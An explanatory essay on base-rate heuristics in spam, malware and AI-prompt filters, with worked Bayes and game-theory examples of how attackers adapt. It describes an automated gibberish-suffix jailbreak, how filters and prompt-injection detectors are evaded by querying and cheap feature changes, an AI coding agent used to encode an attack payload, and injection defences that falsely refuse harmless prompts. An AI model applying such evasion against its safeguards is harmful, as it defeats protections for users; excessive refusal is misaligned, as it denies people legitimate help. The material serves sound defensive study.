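# Base-rate heuristics in content filters and how they fail when attackers adapt

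## What a base-rate heuristic is and where filters use one

Content filters screen email, program files and, more recently, the prompts that people send to AI models. Many of them use base-rate heuristics, which are rules that block or flag any item with a feature that innocent items rarely have. To write such a rule, a defender needs only a feature that is common in attacks, rare elsewhere and easy for software to detect, and can skip the harder work of establishing what an item means or does.

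"Large encoded blocks are payloads" is a typical example. Encoding rewrites data in another alphabet without changing the content. The most familiar scheme, Base64, turns any sequence of bytes into text drawn from 64 printable characters, so that systems built for text can carry a picture or a program. A person cannot read the result, and a filter that searches for known phrases or fragments of malicious code will find none unless it decodes the block first. Attackers encode files to impede detection, according to *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. In one case it lists, a 2025 attack on Poland with data-wiping software, the attackers encoded an archive to prevent content analysis. Attackers may also encode data for other reasons. In a breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE, the intruder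 had an AI coding agent encode the payload to avoid restrictions on which characters the target would accept.

Most people have no reason to encode the text of an ordinary message, and in 2002 mail administrators began to notice that encoded messages were often spam. A contributor to *Base64 mail*, a mailing-list thread from that autumn, called encoded web-formatted messages a "high-reliability spam indicator". In November, Eknuplopoopsi (2002), a mail administrator on a forum that has since altered its members' names, posted *Plain text, base64 encoded spam*. The administrator had searched for messages whose entire body was encoded text and found many samples of spam but "not a single sample of real email delivered this way". The post also asked how to write a rule for this. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter from the Apache Software Foundation, has such a rule, which its *20 body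 tests* file describes as "Message text disguised using base64 encoding". The word "disguised" is an inference about the sender's motive, supported only by the rarity of encoded text in ordinary mail.

Eknuplopoopsi had limited the claim to messages in English, which mattered because a feature that is rare in one population of senders can be common in another. In SpamAssassin's bug report 4687, a user pointed out that Microsoft's mail program, freshly installed on a Traditional Chinese edition of Windows, encoded outgoing text by default. The rule therefore fired on ordinary mail from anyone with that setup, and in January 2007 the maintainers exempted the Chinese character set concerned.

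Current guidance doesn't define "large" either. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025) has each organisation tune the length at which an encoded payload should raise an alarm, and gives no number.

### Two meanings of "base rate"

In statistics, the base rate of attacks usually means their prevalence, the share of all content that is malicious. The heuristic is named after a different quantity, the rate at which a feature appears in benign content. The administrator's 2002 argument relied entirely on the feature being rare in benign mail and included no estimate of how much incoming mail was spam. Such a rule often fails because of prevalence, even when its author is right that the feature is rare in benign content.

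A rule for malformed email headers illustrates the difference. Every email should have a line giving the date it was sent, in a format set by a published standard. Ordinary mail programs nearly always get the format right, but some spam tools do not. SpamAssassin's *20 head tests* contains a rule that fires on invalid dates. According to a comment beside the rule, it fired on 2.7267% of spam and 0.0517% of legitimate mail in a test collection. At those rates, it would fire on about 2,727 of 100,000 spam messages and 52 of 100,000 legitimate ones.

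| | Spam | Legitimate mail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 2,727 | 52 | 2,779 |
| Rule does not fire | 97,273 | 99,948 | 197,221 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items the rule fires on, here 52 in 100,000, or about 0.05%. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious items it does not fire on, here 97.3%. Precision is the share of items the rule fires on that are malicious, here 2,727 of 2,779, or 98.1%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the rule fires on malicious items than on benign ones, about 53 for invalid dates.

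Of these measures, only precision depends on how much spam arrives. If 1,000 spam messages arrived instead of 100,000, with the same legitimate mail, the rule would catch 27 of them and still flag 52 legitimate messages, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

The statistics that SpamAssassin's developers use to judge their rules don't account for how common spam is. The documentation page SpamAssassin's *Hit Frequencies* defines a figure called S/O as the percentage of spam a rule hits divided by the sum of the percentages of spam and legitimate mail it hits. The page equates S/O with positive predictive value (precision), but the two are equal only when there is as much spam as legitimate mail, as in the table above, because percentages of each kind of mail don't reflect prevalence. The script that computes the figure, SpamAssassin's *hit-frequencies*, also contains the criteria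 for promoting a new rule, which don't consider prevalence either. A rule needs an S/O of at least 0.95, hits on at least 0.02% of spam, and hits on less than 1% of legitimate mail. An S/O of 0.95 amounts to a likelihood ratio of 19.

For email in the 2000s, the omission probably did little harm. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a long review of the field, describes the vast majority of email traffic as spam, and when attacks are that common, even a mediocre rule has high precision. A filter for rare attacks could not safely use the same criteria.

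### Email, program files and prompts

The invalid-date rule misses more than 97% of spam, so it would be inadequate as a filter on its own. SpamAssassin combines it with other rules. Each rule that matches a message adds points to its score, and the filter marks the message as spam once the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. The manual calls that default "quite aggressive", suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, and advises against deleting marked messages automatically.

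In malware detection the corresponding feature is high entropy. Entropy measures how random a run of data looks. For a file, one counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, converts the counts into proportions *p*, and computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits per byte. Take a run of 1,024 bytes. If a single value fills it, the entropy is 0. If four values occur 256 times each, it is 2 bits. If one of the four fills half the run, another a quarter and the remaining two an eighth each, the run is more predictable and the entropy drops to 1.75 bits. If all 256 values occur four times each, it reaches the maximum of 8.

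Program code and readable text repeat themselves, so their entropy scores are well below the maximum. Compression removes the repetition and encryption scrambles it, and both raise the score. Packing, which stores a program in compressed or encrypted form and restores it when it runs, therefore raises the score too. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* that a scanner inspecting a packed file without running it finds only the unpacking routine and scrambled data. The common rule flags files or sections that score above roughly 7 bits per byte. Li and colleagues trace this threshold to analysts' experience rather than systematic validation.

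That rule can involve two inferences: that high entropy is evidence of packing, and that packing is evidence of malice. The second is much weaker, since honest developers also pack programs to shorten downloads or protect their code. An operator who blocks high-entropy files outright relies on both inferences. The workflow Li and colleagues describe needs only the first, because it sends packed files to a slower, more resource-intensive analysis that unpacks them.

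For AI models the feature is high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. The attack behind the rule is a form of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. In 2023 researchers published an automated method that appends a long string of near-gibberish to a forbidden request, having searched by computer for a string that makes the model comply. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a probability given the ones before it. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition for a text *x* of *t* tokens:

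$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

The perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, and 1,000 if the probability is one in a thousand.

Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 attack prompts with the automated method and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small and by then old language model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. They also tested 79 jailbreaks written by hand, which scored like ordinary text. High perplexity is a by-product of one way of making the attack, and the forbidden request itself can be fluent.

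### Hand-written rules and trained classifiers

In all these examples a person chose the feature and the cut-off, and anyone with access to the rule can read it. A classifier is a model trained to sort content into classes such as allowed and blocked. Its developers supply labelled examples, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Cormack distinguishes hard classifiers, which return a yes or no, from soft ones, which return a degree of suspicion. Many filters compute a degree of suspicion internally and compare it with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

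A trained classifier can draw a better boundary than a person would. Alon and Kamfonas found that a plain perplexity cut-off risked many false positives, because some harmless prompts scored higher than the attacks. Many of those prompts were very short, whereas the attacks were long because of the gibberish they contained. A classifier trained on both perplexity and length used this difference to catch 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks that counted in the test. It caught none of the 23 hand-written attacks, because neither input measured what a prompt requested.

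In that case, the developers at least knew which features they had supplied. When a classifier receives thousands of features, or raw text, training determines which patterns it uses, favouring those that separate the two sets of examples. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) describes a degenerate "packing = malicious" decision process, which a model can easily learn because most packed files in the training data came from malware. This learned rule has the same content as the entropy rule, but nobody wrote it down, so nobody can review it or know that it needs an exemption.

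Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, looked for this by training classifiers on sets of 8,792 Windows programs. Half of each set was always packed malware, and the benign half varied in six steps from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. They then fitted a small, readable decision tree to each classifier's behaviour to see which features most influenced it, and inspected those features in the files. When the benign half was unpacked, the top feature in four out of five runs was a short byte string that a common compiler leaves in uncompressed code. The string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, so the classifier had in effect learned to recognise unpacked files.

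When the benign files were packed as well, the classifiers lost that shortcut and relied instead on fragments of the digital certificates with which software publishers sign their products, which the malware mostly lacked. In a manual sorting of the important features, 85–90% had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That figure depends on the sorters' judgment, and the training data contained no unpacked malware, which made shortcuts more likely. Still, it is telling that the models replaced one rare feature with another convenient correlate while accuracy stayed above 90%, so the usual test score did not reveal the change.

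Defences for AI models have the same weakness. They mainly guard against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads divert it from its user's task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defences on harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 50 percentage points in false refusals, compares those prompts with a different set of harmless ones. Deleting the words from the same prompts is a fairer test, and it suggests that individual words explain much of the error of one filter, ProtectAIv2, but almost none of the error of another, Deepset. False refusals fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAIv2, from 58.5% to 47.7% for LakeraGuard, and by less than a point from 87.6% for Deepset.

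Some learned features, such as an instruction's position in the prompt, would not occur to a rule-writer. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and gave it to a version of the language model Llama 3 with extra training against injection. This version refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. In the training examples for such defences, the injected instruction tends to come late in the prompt.

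Adjusting the threshold may not help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, includes legitimate discussions of computer security, which share vocabulary with attacks but contain no instruction to override anything. The strongest detector's remaining false positives were high-confidence errors, far from the threshold. No type of detector could keep its overall accuracy on attacks high while reducing its false-positive rate to 10% on the hardest benign texts, which were collected from outside sources. The authors hypothesize that detectors rely on surface cues, which is consistent with their results.

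### Durability and cost

Attackers can respond to a heuristic by changing their content, whether a person wrote the heuristic or a classifier learned it. This is called adversarial adaptation. How readily they adapt should depend on the switching cost, meaning what they lose in money, effort or effect by giving up the feature. A spammer can stop encoding a message and still send the advertisement, but an attacker whose only tool produces gibberish has to find another tool. Cormack reported a common belief that filtering methods "become obsolete as quickly as they are invented". Finding out how long a heuristic lasts takes either an adaptive test, in which the attacker may respond to the defence, or the record of a filter in use. A static test cannot show this because its attacks are fixed in advance.

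Assessing a rule also requires knowing how much harm its errors do while it lasts, which error rates alone don't measure. Cormack points out that the harm from a lost email depends on how important and urgent it was and on whether the recipient would have learned its contents some other way. The harm from a missed attack varies at least as much, from an unwanted advertisement to a wiped computer.

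## What probability and game theory predict

A rule's precision depends on prevalence as well as on its error rates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives precision from the prevalence π, the false-positive rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, which is the share of malicious items on which the rule fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

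The numerator is the share of all content that is both malicious and flagged, and the denominator adds the flagged benign content.

Suppose a filter handles 10 million items a day and 100 of them are malicious, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. Its rule flags 80% of malicious items and 0.1% of benign ones. Each day the rule raises 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 80 in 10,080, or just under 0.8%. A reviewer would open about 126 flagged items for every attack found.

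Yet the rule's likelihood ratio is 800, far above the 19 that SpamAssassin's developers ask of a new rule. Bayes' rule written in terms of odds shows how both figures can be right:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Before the rule fires, the odds that an item is malicious are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies them by 800, which brings them to about 1 to 125. The likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000 for an alarm to bring the odds to even.

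Better detection would barely help, since even a rule that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 1%. Reducing the false-positive rate by a factor of ten, with detection unchanged, would raise precision to 7.4%. For half the alarms to be true, the rule could fire on at most about 8 of every million benign items.

### Axelsson's limit on false alarms

The best-known application of this arithmetic to computer security concerns intrusion detection systems, which search computer and network logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful such a system can be. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore prevalence when interpreting a test. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate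 for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million audit records (log entries) a day and has one or two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. With two intrusions, 20 of the million records are signs of an attack. If every ten records are grouped into one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

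Under these assumptions, Axelsson concluded that the system needed to raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 100,000 benign events. At that rate, 66% of alarms would be true if the system detected every intrusion, and 58% if it detected a more realistic 70%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, a precision of 2%.

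The target also depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a longer version of Axelsson's argument, notes that nobody had run experiments on this with security staff. He turned instead to research on operators of power stations, mills and large ships, which seemed to indicate that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

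The longer version also compares the target with published test results. Anomaly detectors closely resemble base-rate heuristics because they flag whatever is unusual for a user or system. Their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known attacks, came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to real networks. In the largest test, the attacks differed between the training and test data, but he suspected that the background traffic did not, which would mean the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar benign activity.

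Axelsson expected the problem to persist, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. A similar imbalance now arises with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of software for detecting agents hijacked by an attacker. In test sets that also included normal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one 87.9% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. If 2% of sessions were attacked, the detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for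 every true one.

Another detector, in *PIDS-Bench*, has a precision of 89.3% when one prompt in ten is an injection, 43.1% when it is one in a hundred and 7.0% when it is one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is about 75 in all three cases, so the decline is due entirely to the lower prevalence. At the prevalence in the daily example, the detector's precision would be below 0.1%.

Some evaluators now report detection at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses 1% because a filter that screens everything an agent's tools return will see far more benign outputs than injected ones. Even this rate is lenient for rare attacks, since it limits the likelihood ratio to at most 100.

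Bayes' rule also treats benign content as a fixed mixture. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the proportion of benign sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A false-positive rate measured on one organisation's traffic may therefore be wrong for another's.

### When blocking pays

A precision of 0.8% does not by itself make a rule useless. In the daily example, blocking everything the rule flags prevents 80 attacks and stops about 10,000 benign items. If a missed attack costs *M* and a wrongly blocked item costs *B*, blocking pays when 80*M* is greater than 10,000*B*. In general, the condition is

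$$\frac{M}{B} > \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{(1-\pi) f}{\pi d}$$

and here the break-even ratio is about 125. If each blocked benign message costs its sender and recipient a dollar's worth of trouble, the average attack has to do more than $125 of damage.

Blocking everything would also do less harm than the rule if a miss were more than about 500,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, because the rule passes about 9,990,000 benign items and only 20 malicious ones. Between the two limits, the operator does best to follow the rule.

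Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, based a method for comparing and tuning detectors on this kind of reasoning. With *C* for the ratio *M*/*B*, they give the expected cost per item of acting on every alarm, in units of one false alarm, as

$$(1-\pi) f + C \pi (1-d)$$

They took the prevalence from a 1998 trial sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were attempted intrusions. They set *C* at 500 and considered a detector with five settings, modelled on one from the trial. The setting with the lowest expected cost, 0.009 per session, detected 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms on 15 sessions in 100,000. The setting with the fewest false alarms raised them on 2 sessions in 100,000 but detected 60% of intrusions, at an expected cost of 0.013. By Bayes' rule, precision is 24% at the first setting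 and 66% at the second. An operator who insisted that most alarms be true would therefore choose the setting with the higher expected cost.

For this reason, Ulvila and Gaffney regard a false-alarm target such as Axelsson's as an incomplete measure. Their formula, however, assumes that someone responds to every alarm. If low precision leads staff to ignore alarms, the effective detection rate falls and the formula underestimates the loss. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on staff responding, but it harms the people whose 10,000 items disappear each day.

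Operators can also respond in less disruptive ways than blocking. If a scanner sends packed programs to a slower analysis instead of deleting them, a false alarm only causes a delay. That makes *B* smaller and can justify a rule that would do too much harm if it blocked programs. Operators can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long an operator should wait after an alarm about a user. In its simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than policies often used in practice, including acting after a set number of alarms.

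Combining rules can, in theory, help even more. Suppose the filter had a second rule with the same error rates and blocked only items that triggered both rules. If the rules' errors were independent, the filter would catch 64 attacks a day and block about 10 benign items, for a precision of 86%. In practice, errors often coincide. For example, an outdated mail program might both encode its messages and misformat their dates, so its users' messages would trigger both rules every time.

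### An attacker who responds

The calculation so far has taken the attackers' behaviour as given. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drops that assumption and models the problem as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Each item is a list of feature values, with benign and malicious items drawn from different probability distributions, and Adversary can alter only the malicious ones. Adversary gains utility Δ*U* whenever an item that Classifier would have caught gets through instead. Each alteration subtracts from Adversary's utility, and the amount subtracted includes any loss of effect, such as when a spammer's edited advertisement no longer sells the product.

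For each malicious item *x* that Classifier would catch, Adversary looks for *x′*, the cheapest altered version that would pass. If *W*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of the alteration, Adversary's best strategy *A* is

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } W(x,x') < \Delta U \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Bayes' rule, Adversary's changes affect only the probability of seeing a given item if it is malicious. The prevalence of malicious content and the distribution of benign content stay the same. If Adversary's costs are known, Classifier can calculate the changed probability by finding which original items Adversary would have turned into the observed item and adding up their probabilities.

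Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection of email with 481 spam messages, using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It missed 94 of the original spam messages. When Adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, naive Bayes missed all 481, while a version that anticipated the changes missed 93. This result is a best case, because the second classifier knew Adversary's costs and strategy exactly.

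False positives fell from two to none. Once spammers stop sending the original kind of message, any message that still resembles it is probably legitimate, and a classifier that accounts for this can let it through. The same reasoning applies to a base-rate heuristic when attackers have abandoned the feature it relies on.

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if each change to an item either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open. Finding the equilibrium requires knowing the exact probability of every possible item, which neither side knows in practice. When they simulated many rounds of the word-adding game, the players' strategies never settled. Words typical of legitimate mail became signs of spam once spam was full of them,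 so Adversary stopped using them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

Later models give more weight to how adaptation affects the attack itself. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) found that very few earlier studies included the attacker's trade-off between adapting to a classifier and keeping the attack effective, and they consider that trade-off essential for solutions that work in practice.

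### How much an attacker can learn by trying

Adversary in this game knows everything about the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered that unrealistic and asked how many attempts an attacker would need to find out enough. In their model, the attacker submits items as queries and learns only whether the classifier *c* blocks each one. The attacker knows what the features are, and begins with one item that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. A cost function *a*(*x*) measures how much worse each version *x* serves the attacker than the ideal one. The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the best version that gets through:

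$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) = 0 means that the classifier passes the item.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable if an attacker can always find a version with this minimal cost using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. Polynomial growth, such as the square of the number of features, may be manageable, but exponential growth, which doubles the work with each added feature, soon becomes unmanageable. They also define a weaker standard, under which the attacker need only come within a fixed factor of the minimal cost.

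Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, much as SpamAssassin does with its points. If the features are continuous, an attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as desired with polynomially many queries. If each feature is either present or absent and every change has the same cost, the attacker can get within twice the minimal cost. In their trial on spam filters, the results were better than this guarantee.

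The second result holds even though working out which features matter at all is NP-complete, a standard mark of computational difficulty. Attackers can therefore find an easy way past a filter without fully understanding it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the finding to a wider family of filters, in which either the blocked items or the passed ones form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

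Some classifiers are hard to evade by querying. If a classifier passed only two items and blocked all others, an attacker who knew one of them might need exponentially many queries to find the other. But such a classifier would be useless as a filter because it would also block nearly all benign content.

A base-rate heuristic usually uses one feature and one cut-off, so an attacker has little to discover, or nothing if the rule is public, as SpamAssassin's rules are. For a hidden rule, the theory covers how many queries an attacker needs but not how hard they are to make. An operator who limits attempts or closes accounts can make even a modest number difficult. Lowd and Meek also assumed that the classifier does not change during the attack, and they left open whether what an attacker learns about a frequently retrained filter remains useful.

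### Switching costs

For a rule about a single feature, the attacker's choice reduces to comparing two payoffs. Let *V* be the value to the attacker of an item that gets through, *d* the chance that the rule catches an item with the feature, and *s* the switching cost. Keeping the feature is worth (1 − *d*)*V* on average. Dropping it is worth *V* − *s*, provided that no other rule catches the new version. The attacker should switch when

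$$s < dV$$

An attacker with a payoff of 10 and a 0.8 chance of being caught can expect 2 by keeping the feature. If dropping the feature lowers the payoff by 3, switching yields 7, so the attacker switches. If dropping it lowers the payoff by 9, switching yields only 1, so the attacker keeps the feature even though the filter catches four out of five items.

The rule has the same false-positive rate, detection rate and likelihood ratio in both cases, so a feature's rarity in benign content does not determine how long a rule based on it will last. A higher detection rate can make a rule stop working sooner. If the chance of being caught were 0.2 instead of 0.8, keeping the feature would be worth 8, and the attacker with a switching cost of 3 would keep using it.

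It also matters whether the attacker bears the cost once or on every item. An attacker who loses 9 on every altered item, perhaps because the altered version persuades fewer people, will keep the feature indefinitely. If the 9 is a single payment for a new tool, switching is worthwhile from the second item onwards, because each item sent without the feature brings in 8 more than before. Other filters can make switching less attractive. If they would catch 60% of the altered items, switching would raise the expected income per item only from 2 to 4, which would not cover even a cost of 3 per item.

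Attackers can also give up. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models an attack with a benefit *b* and a launch cost *c*, and finds that attackers lose on average once the chance of being stopped exceeds 1 − *c*/*b*. With a benefit of 10 and a launch cost of 2.5, that threshold is 0.75. Attackers who face a 0.8 chance of being stopped and a switching cost of 9 would lose on average whether or not they switched, so they should give up. True alarms fall whether attackers switch or give up, so the defender cannot tell from alarm counts alone whether a rule deters attacks or attackers are avoiding it.

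In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of switching costs to trained classifiers. Their dataset described 11,055 websites by 30 features each. Some were phishing sites, which imitate legitimate ones to steal passwords or money. They scored each possible change to a site by the effort it would take, from one for changes a phisher could make within a day to four or more for changes that take weeks, such as building up a domain's history. Four types of classifier, from a simple linear model to large collections of decision trees, all separated phishing from legitimate sites almost perfectly when tested on sites that had not been changed to evade them.

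For all four, the median minimum cost of a successful evasion was two units, and over 80% of those minimum-cost evasions concentrated on three low-cost features of how a site presents itself. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing the features, not on the complexity of the model. If one low-cost change gets many sites past a classifier, a more sophisticated one that relies on the same features won't make those sites any harder to disguise. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, but they report that multiplying all of them by the same factor left the pattern intact.

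### The daily example after attackers adapt

Suppose all 100 malicious items in the daily example have the feature, each comes from a different attacker, and the rule still catches 80% of the items that have the feature. If 90 of the attackers have a switching cost of 3 and the other 10 have a switching cost of 9, the 90 will switch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
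| Attacks missed | 20 | 92 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Likelihood ratio | 800 | 80 |
| Break-even cost ratio | about 125 | about 1,250 |

The false alarms stay the same because people who send benign items have no reason to react. For an operator who considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule was useful at first, because stopping 80 attacks was worth 40,000 false alarms and it caused only 10,000. Now it stops eight attacks, which is worth 4,000 false alarms, and still causes 10,000, so the operator would do better without it.

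If the operator removed the rule, attackers would return to using the feature, and the operator would then want the rule again. The operator can avoid this cycle by applying the rule to a random sample of items. If the sample is slightly less than 37.5% of items, an attacker who keeps the feature has just under a 0.3 chance of being caught. The attacker's expected payoff is then slightly more than 7, the payoff from switching after subtracting its cost of 3, so all 100 attackers keep the feature. The rule catches about 30 of them a day and raises about 3,750 false alarms, which returns the break-even ratio to 125.

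Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) compares two ways of setting up fraud-detection software. Decision theory treats fraudsters' behaviour as fixed, while game theory lets them respond. In most circumstances the game-theoretic settings cost firms less, because the decision-theoretic ones were often too strict or too lenient. Decision theory did as well or better in some cases where the two methods gave similar settings and both sides moved at once. It also needs only an estimate of how common fraud is, whereas game theory requires the fraudsters' gains and costs, which are harder to estimate. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* disputes the extent of this contrast and identifies many situations in which decision analysis handles strategic opponents just as well.

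Methods like the random-checking scheme depend on strong assumptions. The operator has to know the attackers' switching cost, and the attackers have to know, or work out, how often the operator checks. If they overestimate the checking rate, they switch anyway. Real attackers may also misjudge their own interests, copy one another or stay with a familiar tool out of habit.

These models also leave out time, so they predict which attackers will switch but not whether they will take a day or several years. A rule that attackers take years to adapt to may be well worth using.

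The false-positive rate is also an assumption in these models, set at 0.1% in the daily example. If the rule fired on 0.3% of benign items instead, it would raise about 30,000 false alarms a day, and the break-even cost ratio would be about 375 even before any attacker responded.

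## Surveys of benign content that trips the rules

Defenders can measure a false-positive rate, rather than assume it, by counting how often the feature that the rule flags appears in a sample of benign content. Researchers have done this for packed programs, rewritten web code and suspicious patterns in software packages. In most of these surveys, the feature was common in benign content, sometimes nearly as common as in attacks.

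### Packed programs

In *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci studied about 3 million program downloads, which monitoring software from the security company Trend Micro recorded on 1.1 million computers over seven months of 2014. They found known packers in 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the benign ones, so a rule that flagged packed files would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.07. Of the 69 packers they identified, 35 appeared in both malicious and benign files.

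*Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate from the WildList, a register of viruses in circulation, that 92% of packed programs hide harmful behaviour. That estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the figures above, because precision, here the share of packed programs that are malicious, depends on how much malware is in the collection. Rahbarinia and colleagues labelled 9.9% of their files malicious and 2.3% benign, so 81% of the labelled files were malicious. Among the packed ones, the share was 82%. In a collection with more malware, precision could reach 92% even if packing were almost useless as evidence.

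The 2014 survey's estimate that 54% of benign files were packed is uncertain. Even after two years, 83% of the files remained unclassified. If half of those were benign, the labelled benign files would be only about 5% of all the benign ones. The collection also left out updates from major vendors and any file that 20 of the monitored machines had already downloaded. Unless a file was on a list of known good software, it counted as benign only if every antivirus engine consulted had passed it. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues found in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020) that some engines flag ordinary programs once they are packed. The labelling may therefore have removed packed files from the benign group and made 54% an underestimate.

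Other surveys got very different rates, partly because they defined packing differently. *ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that recognises the traces of particular packers, and counted installers as packed. Aghakhani and colleagues combined several methods on files from a security vendor's customers and regard their rates as lower bounds. The experiment in Dark Reading's trade-press article *Unpacking Packed Malware* counted only programs that showed packing behaviour while they ran. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) looked for off-the-shelf packers in macOS programs.

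| Survey | Programs | Packed, benign | Packed, malicious | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahbarinia and colleagues | Windows downloads, 2014 | 54% | 58% | 1.07 |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Windows, vendor's customers, 2015–2018 | up to 50% | 75% | about 1.5 |
| Qaiser and colleagues | Windows, 200,000 files | 73.08% | 76.20% | 1.04 |
| Dark Reading | Recently observed programs, undated | 6% | 37% | about 6 |
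| Attigah and Igbe | macOS, about 89,000 files | 0.01% | 1.36% | about 140 |

The samples and definitions differ, so the rise in the benign rate from 54% in 2014 to 73% in 2026 is not good evidence of a trend. The gap between 73% and 6% suggests that much of what a scanner recognises as packing in benign software is an installer or some other wrapper, though differences between the samples may also explain part of the gap.

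The heuristic's premise clearly holds only on macOS, where the rule is of little use. It would miss more than 98% of the malware because hardly anyone packs Mac programs for any purpose. The high likelihood ratio is also based on about four packed files among the 44,457 that no antivirus engine had flagged.

A defender might narrow the rule to flag only certain packers. Rahbarinia and colleagues found that three packers, Molebox, NSPack and Themida, appeared only on malicious files. But Aghakhani and colleagues describe Themida as a commercial product that legitimate companies use to protect their software. A survey can miss these companies if its benign files resemble those in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), which are mainly freeware and open-source programs, whose developers seldom use protection. That collection under-represents commercial software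 such as video games, whose developers use protection most. A rule against Themida could produce no false positives on such a collection and still block legitimate games once deployed.

### Entropy thresholds

The entropy rule also adds errors. According to Bertrand Van Ouytsel and colleagues, the first academic proposal for such a rule had target rates of 3.8% for false positives and 0.5% for false negatives, but these were calculated and not verified by experiment.

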